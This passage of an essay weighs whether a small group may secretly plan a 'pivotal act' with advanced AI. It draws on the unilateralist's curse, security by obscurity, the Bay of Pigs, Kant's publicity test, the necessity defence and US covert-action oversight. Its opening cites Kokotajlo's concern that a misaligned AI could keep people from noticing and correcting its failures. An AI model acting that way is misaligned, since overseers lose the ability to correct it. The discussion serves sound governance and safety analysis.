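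Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that the small group believes is aligned. He reasons that some alignment failures lead an AI to stop people from noticing and fixing them. One such failure in a very capable system could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried development to produce at least a few.

He used to think that openness about AGI was harmful because it would set off an intense race, and the winner would be somebody who neglected safety or used AGI to seize power. He now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that secrecy would keep information from the American public but not from China, much as the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He had also assumed that the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to get it first, but he now expects that even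 good people would be tempted to abuse it. Finally, he had thought openness meant publishing everything, but a project can let outsiders examine an AI's abilities and the case for its safety without sharing the AI itself.

Kokotajlo concedes that openness would let some bad actors learn some things sooner, and that the same "tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions. But he expects that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking the safety case. He says he is not confident in these guesses. The strongest part of his argument is that the risk of leaks gives honest planners a reason to exclude people who could correct them.

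### Five groups and one bad act

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that well-intentioned, unbiased groups can still take harmful actions too often. If several groups can each act alone, and each relies on its own estimate of the act's value, the most optimistic group's estimate determines whether the act happens. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most.

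Suppose five groups could each carry out a pivotal act whose true value is −1, so that it would do more harm than good. Each group's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A group thinks the act is worthwhile if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that all five groups avoid this mistake is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one of them acts is about 58%.

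If the groups averaged their estimates first, their errors would partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the average would be 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the average would be positive only about 1% of the time. Averaging would also help the groups recognise a good act. If the true value were +1, a single group's estimate would be positive 84% of the time, and the average of five estimates would be positive 99% of the time.

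Groups can only average their estimates if they know about each other and are willing to talk. Bostrom and colleagues note that the parties may be unable to identify one another, and that sharing the information may itself be dangerous. A laboratory with a secret plan can't ask another laboratory's opinion without revealing the plan. It might never learn that four other groups had rejected the same idea, which would have been a good reason to reconsider.

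A group can partly correct for the curse without telling anyone. It can assume that every other group able to act has judged the act harmful, and so go ahead only if its own estimate of the act's value is above zero by some margin. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two groups and 1 for four. With four groups and a true value of −1, using that threshold cuts the chance that at least one group acts from 50% to about 9%. But a group has to guess how many others there are, which is difficult if they are secretive too. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that real people can reliably reason this way.

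The curse strictly applies only if several groups could act. A single leader would still be wrong 16% of the time in the example, and its lead may be partly due to others' disagreement. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some parties may be unable to carry out an initiative because they thought it was a bad idea and stopped developing the means. A laboratory that is the only one with a pivotal act ready should consider whether the others were slower or just disagreed.

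The benefit of averaging also depends on the groups making different mistakes. Researchers at the leading AI companies read the same papers and move between the same employers, and they may ask similar AI models for advice. If their errors have a common part, averaging can't remove it:

| Share of the error variance common to all five groups | Chance that at least one acts alone | Chance that they act on their average |
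|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 1% |
| Half | 41% | 10% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

In the last row, consulting the other four groups is a waste of time. Someone from a different profession or country, or a known opponent of the idea, would be a more useful adviser than another researcher with the same training.

Bostrom and colleagues advise groups against acting alone, but they acknowledge that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse did some good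 by offsetting it. History is also a weak guide to irreversible acts, since the world could recover from most of the mavericks' mistakes. But in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that they could do little harm, and they destroyed large areas of farmland.

### Who finds the flaws first?

Most security specialists reject the argument, often made by software companies, that hiding how a system works protects it from attack. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, built the first rigorous model of one of their reasons. In the model, good hackers report the flaws they find so that somebody can fix them, while bad hackers exploit the flaws or sell them. Each hacker chooses a system to examine, and only closed systems have a cost to examine. A hacker is more likely to find a flaw first if they are more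 skilled than others examining the same system. Both types are equally skilled on average, but bad hackers tend to gain more from success.

In an example with invented numbers, two equally skilled hackers each choose to examine either an open system or a closed one, and each has a 20% chance of being bad. Finding a flaw is worth 20 to a bad hacker and 5 to a good one, and examining the closed system costs 3. Suppose bad hackers choose the closed system and good ones the open system. A hacker who picks the closed system then wins 90% of the time, because there is seldom any competition, and one who picks the open system wins 60% of the time. A bad hacker expects 20 × 0.9 − 3 = 15 from the closed system and 12 from the open one. A good hacker expects 1.5 from the closed system and 3 from the open one. Neither gains by switching, so only bad hackers examine the closed system.

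The effort of getting into a closed system deters people with little to gain, and most of those people are honest. Park and Park call this adverse selection. In less extreme versions, honest and bad hackers both examine open and closed systems, but a flaw in a closed system is still more likely to be found by a bad hacker.

In the two-hacker version, the result holds only if the prize for a bad hacker is at least twice the cost of examining the closed system. If the prize is smaller, everyone may leave the closed system alone, in which case obscurity works. In the larger versions, the result holds only if there are enough hackers that somebody is likely to examine each system, and if the most strongly motivated are more often bad. Park and Park estimated how many hackers are enough when a fifth of them are bad. If the average bad hacker gains at least a third more than the average good one,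 63 or fewer are enough in every case they tried. If the difference is only about 5%, the estimate rises as high as 4,303.

A rival may well find a flaw in a secret plan for a pivotal act before an outside expert can report it to the planners. A foreign intelligence service will spend a great deal to read such a plan and could use the flaw to defeat it. A professor who might spot the same flaw has little to gain from trying and may risk prosecution.

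But the model fits a one-time act less well than it fits software. Park and Park treat it as a good outcome when an honest hacker finds a flaw first, because somebody can then repair it, but they don't model the repair. Nobody can repair a pivotal act once it has begun, and a flaw made public then helps only those trying to stop it. Planners can still change or drop a plan that is under review, so scrutiny is most valuable early and may become dangerous close to the date. Even early warnings are useful only if somebody has time to act on them. Park and Park note that AI tools now find software flaws faster than human developers can fix them. Planners with a lead of a few months could face a similar backlog of unanswered objections.

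The hackers in the model also know which systems exist. Neither good nor bad examiners would find a plan that nobody outside has heard of, so the argument applies best to shallow secrets and to deep ones that have leaked to a rival. But the model covers only flaws that do harm when an enemy finds them. If the planners wrongly believe that their AI is aligned, it can cause a disaster without any rival's help, so secrecy offers no protection.

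### Setting fire to the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project is a good example of a small, secret group getting an enormous question right. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it could not.

The later written version of the argument compares how fast a fusion reaction in hot air releases energy with how fast the air loses it, mainly as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the release is faster. Where the physicists were unsure of a number, they deliberately chose one that exaggerated the danger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the 1946 report's conclusion that the losses always exceed the gains. The margin was narrowest, a factor of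 about 1.6, at temperatures far higher than any bomb then under consideration could reach. The report still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 two scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ruled out the danger more firmly.

Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to have arguments with equally high stakes, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". The bomb designers' question had a definite answer, and they understood the relevant physics well enough to put a pessimistic limit on what they didn't know. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation to show that an AI will keep the goals its developers intended. The bomb project had also recruited many of the world's best nuclear physicists, so Teller's worry went straight to people who could test it. A laboratory that keeps its best critics out can't count on concerns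 reaching people who can test them.

The American weapons programme also badly miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15, largely because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. It is hard to know whether outsiders would have caught the mistake. The designers learned of it from the test and could correct their next bomb.

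### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days and captured nearly 1,200. The invasion's supporters had hoped for a Cuban uprising. They told President Kennedy that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape into the mountains and fight as guerrillas, but the mountains were about 80 miles away, across a swamp.

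The CIA's operations branch planned the Bay of Pigs invasion without formally consulting the agency's own intelligence analysts, who were supposed to know how strong Castro was. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, asked if his Cuba specialists could study the idea. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because knowledge of the plan was restricted to a small group. Government analysts had already concluded that Castro was firmly in control, so the specialists would probably have doubted that Cubans would rise up against him.

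Secrecy also made the plan worse. Kennedy wanted to be able to deny that the United States was involved, so he rejected an earlier landing site, near the town of Trinidad, as too conspicuous, although it was close to the mountains. For the same reason, he later cancelled a second air strike meant to destroy the rest of Castro's air force. Both decisions made the invasion harder to win, and few people who knew about them were in a position to ask whether the plan still made sense.

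Castro was expecting an invasion. *The New York Times* had reported in January that Americans were helping to train an anti-Castro force at a base in Guatemala. Secrecy therefore excluded American experts on Cuba from the planning without hiding the threat from Castro. Kennedy later told an editor at the paper that fuller reporting might have saved him from a colossal mistake.

However, some sceptics did reach the president. Senator William Fulbright argued against the invasion at a meeting two weeks beforehand, and the White House adviser Arthur Schlesinger wrote memos opposing it, but Kennedy went ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reviewed an earlier version of the plan and given it a "fair" chance of success. The officer who led the review later said that "fair" meant about 30%, but nobody told Kennedy the number. Wider circulation of the plan would have brought in better evidence about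 Cuba, though Kennedy could still have ignored it.

### Operations that nobody can rehearse

Even honest planners might have no way to tell whether a large operation would work. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument about nuclear weapons in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right against an opponent using decoys. A national air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators can learn from its faults because it runs every day, whereas a disarming strike happens only once.

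Fearon doubts that AGI would solve the problem. It could improve the simulations, but they would still rest on simplifying assumptions, and without real trials nobody could easily tell whether the new forecasts were better or badly misleading. Even a small forecasting error could matter in a long operation. Suppose an operation has 1,000 independent steps and fails if any of them fails. If each step works 99.99% of the time, the operation has about a 90% chance of success, but if each works 99.9% of the time, the chance falls to about 37%. Planners would need thousands of realistic trials of a single step to tell these reliabilities apart.

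A pivotal act could be easier than a disarming nuclear strike. Data centres can't be hidden in the ocean, and the act might still succeed if the projects it missed were too small to be dangerous. But planners who had to stop every dangerous project, including hidden ones, would face much the same problem as planners of a disarming strike. Their targets might also include the AI projects of nuclear-armed states. By Fearon's reasoning, those states would still have their nuclear weapons afterwards and could threaten to use them if enough was at stake.

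Outside reviewers couldn't rehearse the operation either, so openness would not supply the missing data, but they might be less willing than the planners to believe a confident estimate. Secrecy does rule out some partial tests, since a large exercise would attract attention. Kokotajlo compares AI development with SpaceX's rockets, which engineers simulate in detail using well-understood physics. The rockets have still blown up, and the engineers have fixed the fault and tried again. A pivotal act would have to work without earlier failures to learn from.

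### The case for a small group

People who favour secrecy can accept much of this and still argue that large groups are worse, because they leak, move slowly and make mistakes of their own. The unilateralist's curse even supports their point about leaks, since one person is enough to expose a secret. Bostrom and colleagues apply the curse to cases in which any member of a group can spoil a joint effort, and they note that information is more likely to come out when more journalists have access to it.

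The costs and benefits of adding people can be compared, at least roughly. Take the harmful act with a value of −1 again, and suppose that each judge has a 1% chance of leaking the plan:

| Independent judges | Chance that their average favours the harmful act | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 10% |

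Most of the improvement comes from the first few reviewers, which suggests that planners don't need hundreds of them to avoid this kind of error. But the reviewers must be independent. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, as it could be among like-minded insiders, adding more reviewers can't reduce the risk of this kind of error below about 8%, but it keeps increasing the risk of a leak.

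These numbers do not show that five people are enough for a real plan. A pivotal act raises questions about AI, military operations, foreign governments and much else, and someone who understands one of these subjects may be no help with another. A hidden technical flaw may also take many people a long time to find, which is why Kokotajlo wants far more researchers to study the AI itself.

Delay is a more serious objection to review if the planners' lead is as short as they believe. If they have a three-month lead, a one-month review uses a third of it. If the act is the only way to prevent a catastrophe, that delay could make them too late to prevent it. But planners are poorly placed to judge whether they have time for criticism, because their belief that they don't may be one of their mistakes. If they had planned for a review from the start, critics could have begun work long before the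 AI was ready.

Openness could shorten the lead as well. In the comments under *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader argued that disclosure would point competitors towards the right research and help them attract investment. Another replied that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is happening already, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype because they lack credible sources. Another comment estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make companies spend less on safety.

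Open debate doesn't guarantee a good decision. Americans argued publicly for months about whether to invade Iraq, and Congress authorised the war in October 2002 based on claims about weapons that did not exist. Secrecy also contributed to that error, since the full intelligence assessment was classified and few members of Congress read it.

A secret group can also correct itself. When Kennedy learned in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, he kept this secret for six days while a small group of advisers debated what to do. Most of them first favoured an air strike, and they might have chosen one under public pressure to respond at once. By the end of the week most preferred a naval blockade, which Kennedy adopted. The group included Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader personally, whereas the planners of the Bay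 of Pigs had kept the State Department's Cuba specialists out. The advisers still did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

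## Can a secret plan be legitimate?

Kennedy's advisers debated the Cuban missiles in secret, but they were advising an elected president whom the constitution put in command of the armed forces. The head of an AI company has no comparable standing. Even if the company's AI did what its developers intended, and the pivotal act worked and made the world safer, people whose computers it disabled could still ask who gave the company the right to decide.

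### The objection from consent

Someone who makes a decision that binds other people owes them a chance to authorise or contest it. A group that plans in secret denies them that chance before it acts, and if nobody can undo the act, they don't get the chance afterwards either. On this argument, the group has no right to act, however good its judgement.

The duty to give people a say has exceptions. A passer-by can pull a child out of the road without anyone's permission, because the rescue takes nothing from anyone and gives the passer-by no power over others in the street. This exception is harder to apply to a pivotal act, which would destroy property, close off a technology and probably leave the group responsible able to do the same again. The duty also requires only a chance to contest the decision, which is less than a veto. A family that voted against a new road, for example, can still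 take the builders to court. Planners might therefore owe people a hearing even if they could never get everyone's agreement.

Whether secrecy denies people a say depends on what the planners hide. If the public has approved a practice in general terms, officials may be able to conceal a particular use of it without denying anyone a say. No public has yet approved pivotal acts in general terms, so a company planning one today couldn't justify its secrecy this way.

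Planners have a better answer to the point about irreversibility. They can reply that extinction is irreversible too, and that a project about to build an uncontrollable AI doesn't have the world's consent either. They can add that an act that gave humanity the stable period MIRI wanted would leave people with more choices than they would otherwise have. This argument gives somebody a reason to stop the reckless project, but it doesn't show that this company may do it, or that the company may disable careful projects too. It also assumes that the planners would give up their power afterwards, and everyone else would have only their word for that.

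### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret policies in his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general policy behind it, is incompatible with being made public. If announcing a policy would make everyone oppose it, so that it could succeed only in secret, Kant took this as a sign that it was unjust.

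One of Kant's examples is close to a pivotal act. He argued that weaker states may not join together to attack a growing power that has not yet harmed them, because if they announced such a policy, the stronger state would strike first and bring about the harm they feared. Planners of a pivotal act likewise expect rivals to attack if they learn of the plan, but conclude that they must hide it, whereas Kant would conclude that they must drop it.

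Taken literally, the test forbids too much. A police raid on the mafia would fail if its date were announced, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. In June 1944 the Allies concealed when and where they would land in France, and worked hard to make the Germans expect them near Calais. But the policy of invading was no secret, and the German army had spent years fortifying the coast. Both policies could work even when publicly known, as long as the details of the particular operation stayed secret.

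This saves the test from absurdity but makes it easier to pass, since anyone can describe a plan more vaguely until it sounds harmless. A pivotal act has several possible descriptions:

| Policy | Effect of announcing it |
|---|---|
| "We will disable these data centres on 3 March." | Defeats the plan, as it would any raid |
| "Whoever reaches AGI first may disable everyone else's AI projects." | Gives rivals a reason to attack or to race |
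| "Somebody should stop AI from killing everyone." | Provokes hardly any opposition |

Kant did not say how general the wording should be. The middle version fails, and it seems the right one to test because it identifies who may act and against whom, the points others would want to dispute.

The philosopher David Luban suggested a revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds sound. Opposition would count against a policy only if it rested at least partly on good moral grounds, so the mafia's wish to escape arrest wouldn't count. A pivotal act would provoke both kinds of opposition. A developer determined to finish a system it couldn't control is in much the same position as the mafia, but a government with no dangerous project has good reason to object if a foreign company claims control over its industry. A policy of disabling every rival therefore still fails under Luban's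 version, though a policy confined to projects that really were dangerous might pass, provided someone other than their competitor decided which ones were.

Passing Kant's publicity test wouldn't prove that the policy was just. Kant pointed out that someone with clearly superior power doesn't need to conceal their plans. A company with a strong enough AI could announce a pivotal act and carry it out anyway, so the test becomes less useful as the company's lead grows.

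The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick defended nearly the opposite view. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that secrecy can make an action right that would be wrong if done openly, because an open example may spread. One of his examples was lying. An occasional lie may do some good, but if everyone thought lying was acceptable, people would soon stop believing each other. A planner might similarly think that one pivotal act would save the world, but that it would be disastrous if people generally believed such acts were permissible.

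Sidgwick's argument requires the practice to stay rare, and a secret planner can't know that it is. Several laboratories might each decide that their own case is the one exception, as in the unilateralist's curse. Sidgwick admitted that in a community of fully enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify lying if he thought it harmful for others in the same position to lie, because he would have no reason to expect them to act differently. Leaders of rival AI companies who share the same fears and have read the same arguments are close to being such a community.

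### Approving a rule without seeing the plan

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, thinks the conflict between secrecy and accountability arises within democracy itself, because citizens can't hold officials to account without knowing what they do, but some policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew the details. His solution is second-order publicity, in which the public debates what officials may keep secret, who may do so and for how long, without learning the secrets. Unmarked police cars work roughly this way. The public knows that the police use them and can vote to ban them, but doesn't know which cars they are.

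Thompson and Amy Gutmann had earlier set out a strict version. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding something. Citizens decide in advance whether the policy is justified and review the details after officials have carried it out. A government that wanted secret prisons would therefore need public approval to have them, but not for the location of each one.

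A legislature could debate a rule for decisive AI interventions on the same terms. The rule would have to name the authority that may act, the evidence it needs and the kinds of project it may target. It could forbid some methods, require agreement from particular people outside the project and expire after a few years unless legislators renewed it. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, suggests another condition, under which representatives could work out of view for a time if they gave a substantial public account afterward.

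None of this requires anyone to reveal a working method, but the wording matters. A law permitting "whatever is necessary to prevent an AI catastrophe" would cover both a cyberattack on one data centre and the destruction of every advanced chip in the world, and people who supported the first might be appalled by the second. Thompson concedes that people judging a general policy often miss what is controversial about a particular use of it.

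In *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018), Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, argues that the problem Thompson is trying to solve mostly doesn't exist. In her view, democratic decisions bind people because of the procedure that produced them. Someone who thinks a law is foolish still has to obey it if parliament passed it properly. Citizens can therefore authorise decisions without knowing their content, as long as officials keep to the procedures and limits that citizens have accepted.

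Mokrosinska applies this only to shallow secrets. A state can tell citizens that a file is classified and that they must leave it alone, but it can't give them any instruction about a file they have never heard of, and citizens can't demand an account of it. She concludes that the Manhattan Project had no democratic authority, even if it helped a democracy survive. At most it was justified wrongdoing, like breaking into a car to get an accident victim to hospital.

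Under both theories, a government has a stronger claim to legitimacy than a company. If authority comes from a procedure, an AI company doesn't have it, because no public procedure has given any company the power to disable other people's computers. If authority comes from an approved rule, the company would need a legislature to approve one, and would then be acting on the legislature's behalf.

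A company might answer that people would consent if they knew what it knew. In a footnote in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Mokrosinska (2018) finds a hint of this idea in Thompson's remark that citizens might well agree, if they had the opportunity, to policies that publicity would ruin. But the planners would be imagining the answer themselves. Unlike a real vote, which can go against them, the answer they imagine will nearly always match what they already think.

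### Would the rule itself alarm rivals?

Second-order publicity depends on people being able to discuss the reasons for a secret without giving it away. Rahul Sagar doubts this in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007). He notes that debating the reasons may help an opponent, and that officials judge how much harm the debate would do. Officials who don't want to justify a policy can say that even explaining it would be dangerous. Citizens who insist on an explanation may get only very general reasons.

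Sagar's example is the American intelligence budget. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, warned Congress that publishing a single figure would start an argument about what it included and why it had changed, which would soon expose the details. Since 2007 the United States has published the total for its main intelligence programme every year while keeping most of the breakdown classified, so Colby exaggerated the danger, at least for budgets.

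Publishing a rule on AI interventions would probably worry rivals more than publishing a budget total. In the starting case of the model of a rival's decision, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of a plan is above 0.2. If publishing the rule raised that estimate from 0.1 to 0.3, the rival would attack unless the rule also cut its possible loss from 100 to below about 67.

A rule could make a government less threatening to a rival than unlimited discretion would, by allowing action only against training runs above a published size and applying the same limit to the government's own companies. A vague rule would give voters little to judge and let rivals imagine the worst. But a rival would have to believe the limits, and it might respond by passing a similar rule of its own.

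The government could also refuse to say whether it had an active plan. American agencies already answer some requests for documents with a "Glomar response", which neither confirms nor denies that the documents exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such a practice can survive Kant's test if the public has debated the permitted grounds for it and there are procedural checks. In the model, this could keep the rival's belief that there is an active plan at 0.3. Confirming a plan would raise it to 1, and the rival would then attack unless its possible loss fell below 20.

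Nuclear policy is an encouraging precedent only up to a point. Nuclear states have described in outline when they might use their weapons, and their rivals have tolerated this. Those statements mostly threaten retaliation, which works as a deterrent only if others know about it. A rule for pivotal acts would threaten a first strike, so the planners would have less reason to publish it.

### The necessity defence

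Planners without an approved rule may argue that catastrophe is imminent and that no legitimate body can act in time. International law has a demanding version of this defence, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, set out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states concerned or of the international community. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the defence.

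These conditions apply to states, but they are a useful test of anyone's plea of necessity, and a pivotal act would be hard to justify under them. Since the act would usually be preventive, its planners would have to argue that their last chance to prevent the harm is imminent, even if the harm is not. That argument is reasonable if they are right about the deadline, but governments have made similar claims before preventive wars. Destroying the world's advanced chips would also damage the essential interests of many countries. A company that had spent years racing towards AGI would also find it hard to deny contributing to the emergency.

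In 1989 Hungary abandoned work on a system of Danube dams that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. It pleaded necessity, arguing that the project threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that the dangers had been uncertain and not imminent, and that Hungary had had other ways of dealing with them. The court also said that a state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. People planning a secret act would be the sole judges of whether it met them, at least until it was over.

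Mokrosinska's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) examines the philosophical version of the defence. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld, for example, has defended the secrecy of the Manhattan Project by arguing that self-preservation is a democracy's most basic task. Supporters of this reasoning can set a threshold to stop it from excusing everything, so that officials must respect accountability unless the danger is grave enough. Mokrosinska thinks the threshold will keep moving, because each new threat that the rule did not foresee becomes a reason to lower it. She cites the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who asks readers to list every emergency that would justify suspending the law and then imagine one that isn't on the list. The government can argue that the new emergency justifies suspending the list.

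In one of her examples, the British government used a veto meant for exceptional circumstances to withhold minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq. The Information Commissioner, who oversees the freedom of information law, observed that if ministers kept using the veto this way, the most significant Cabinet discussions would always count as exceptional.

Mokrosinska concludes that necessity gives nobody authority, although a community may later find no reason to regret what somebody did. Her argument about the moving threshold seems too strong as a general claim. Criminal courts hear pleas of necessity without excusing every crime, because a judge or jury can reject them. The threshold moves most easily when the person who wants to cross it also decides where it is. Letting somebody else decide helps only if they are willing to refuse, and Bruno warns that courts, legislators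 and journalists tend to give way when officials mention national security.

The claim that no forum can act in time should also be assessed separately for general rules and for the final decision to act. Yudkowsky wrote his requirements for an AGI project in 2017, and MIRI published its chain of reasoning the same year. Legislators could have debated a general rule at any point since then. If planners say nothing for years and then plead a lack of time, they have partly created the emergency. The excuse is more plausible for the final decision, which might depend on evidence only a few days old.

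Suppose planners faced certain extinction, had only one way to prevent it, and had nobody they could ask. Many people would want them to act, and it is hard to say they shouldn't. But necessity would excuse only what they had to do. Someone who breaks into a car to save a life doesn't get to keep the car, and the planners would likewise have no claim to the power they gained by acting.

### Trustworthy command

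In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky looks to the people who control the project for protection, and calls this trustworthy command. The governing board should understand the danger well enough to accept safeguards against its own interference, so that a frightened or greedy majority can't order an unsafe use of the AI. He also remarks that some appeals to democratic legitimacy are self-defeating. For example, a company might hand its AI to an elected government out of respect for the voters, and the government might then use it before anyone could control it, killing those voters among others.

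A board that could restrain itself would remove some dangers, but building one is hard. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, which had a stated duty to humanity, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It said little more in public than that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Although the directors had the legal power to remove him, nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

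A company can also try to build a safeguard into the AI. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage from *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". An AI that followed this instruction might refuse to design a pivotal act for its developers. But Anthropic acknowledges that the model's behaviour may not always match the document. The company could also rewrite the document or train another model. A Lawfare article on the same constitution warns against mistaking transparency for institutional legitimacy.

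Self-restraint of either kind is not accountability in Bovens's sense, because it involves no outside forum. It also does little to prevent an act that the board sincerely considers good. Patients have to consent to an operation even if the surgeon has a perfect record, and they can at least look up the record. People who don't know that a plan exists cannot check whether the planners deserve their trust.

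Yudkowsky's remark about democratic legitimacy shows that a legitimate decision can be fatal. If the only choice is between a careful board and a reckless government, the case for the board is strong. But the board would have to predict that the government would be reckless, and it could make the same prediction about any public body that disagreed with it. The planners would again be judging their own case, which is the main weakness of the necessity defence.

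### People abroad

Even if every American voter approved a rule for pivotal acts, the roughly 96% of humanity living outside the United States would have had no part in it. Theories of state secrecy rarely cover people outside the state. Mokrosinska limits her argument to a state and its own citizens, and notes that relations between states are not democratic. Some theorists compare those relations to a lawless state of nature, in which it is doubtful that rights apply. If so, foreigners could not claim that a secret plan violated their rights, but the planners would also have no grounds for complaint if those foreigners attacked them first.

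John Stuart Mill thought that voters should treat the vote as a trust and answer for it to those who could not vote, who in his time included all British women. By the same reasoning, legislators writing a rule on AI interventions should at least hear from people in the countries where the authority might act, though those people would still have no vote.

Few people think foreigners must approve every decision that affects them. When the American central bank raises interest rates, borrowers in other countries pay more, and they have no vote on it. A pivotal act would go much further, because the people carrying it out would use force inside other countries and might permanently decide what people there could build. That gives foreigners a stronger claim to be consulted than ordinary side effects do.

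The United Nations Security Council comes closest to being a body that could authorise such an act. The United States and China both have a veto there, so a project in either country that asked for the Council's approval would have to tell the other. A planner might find a trusted official at home to speak for the public, such as a member of a legislative committee, but the foreign governments with the strongest claim to be consulted are often the ones the planner most wants to keep from finding out.

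The war over Kosovo is probably the planners' best precedent. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Security Council's authorisation, because Russia and China would have vetoed it. An independent commission later called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". But NATO had threatened force in public for months, and its nineteen member governments had agreed to it. Two days after the bombing began, the Council voted twelve to three against a Russian-backed demand to stop it. Opponents could make their case while NATO could still call off the campaign. Kennedy likewise announced his blockade of Cuba two days before it took effect, and won the support of the Organization of American States in between.

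Planners of a secret, irreversible act could not offer foreigners either of those opportunities. They could confide in a few governments that had no advanced AI project to protect and might judge the plan with less self-interest. But each government could leak the plan, and would have authority to speak only for its own citizens.

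## Can a confidential oversight body stand in for the public?

Planners who cannot tell the public about a decisive intervention could still tell a few people who act on the public's behalf. A confidential oversight body is a small group outside a project that learns its secrets and must keep them. In Bovens's terms, it is a forum if it can question the planners, judge their answers and make them face consequences. Its members may be elected officials, unlike the heads of AI companies. The United States has used such bodies since the 1970s, and later investigations revealed much about what their members knew and could do about it.

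### How the American bodies work

In American law, a covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president can authorise one only by making a "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must be in writing, though in an emergency it can be written up to 48 hours after the decision. It must name every agency with a significant role, and it can't authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute.

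The president must normally report the finding to the Senate and House intelligence committees before the action begins. The Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?* notes that Congress expects every member of both committees to hear about every finding. But in extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, instead decides whether the government may wiretap or search suspected foreign agents inside the United States.

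| Body | Who sits | What they learn, and when | Can they stop it? | What they may say outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | About 40 members of Congress from both parties | The finding, normally before the action begins | Not directly, but Congress can refuse money | Nothing classified, unless their chamber follows a special procedure to publish it |
| Gang of Eight | The Speaker and minority leader of the House, the two party leaders in the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee | The finding, before the action begins, unless the president withholds notice | No, but they can object privately | Nothing, in practice not even to committee colleagues |
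| Surveillance court | Eleven federal judges whom the chief justice picks for up to seven years, usually sitting alone | The government's sworn application, before the surveillance or within seven days in an emergency | Yes | Opinions, once the government has removed secrets |

Congress chose not to give its committees a veto. Under the section of law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3091*, intelligence activities do not need the committees' approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) explains that legislators' influence comes mainly from control of funding. The CIA can start a covert action with a reserve fund, but it generally has to ask Congress to refill the fund each year. That gives Congress some power over a decade-long guerrilla war, but it would not help against a pivotal act that was over in a day or one that a company funded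 from its own revenue.

The law has other gaps for someone worried about a pivotal act. It covers only actions by the US government, so a company acting alone would not need a finding. It also exempts "traditional" military activities, which could include a strike on data centres.

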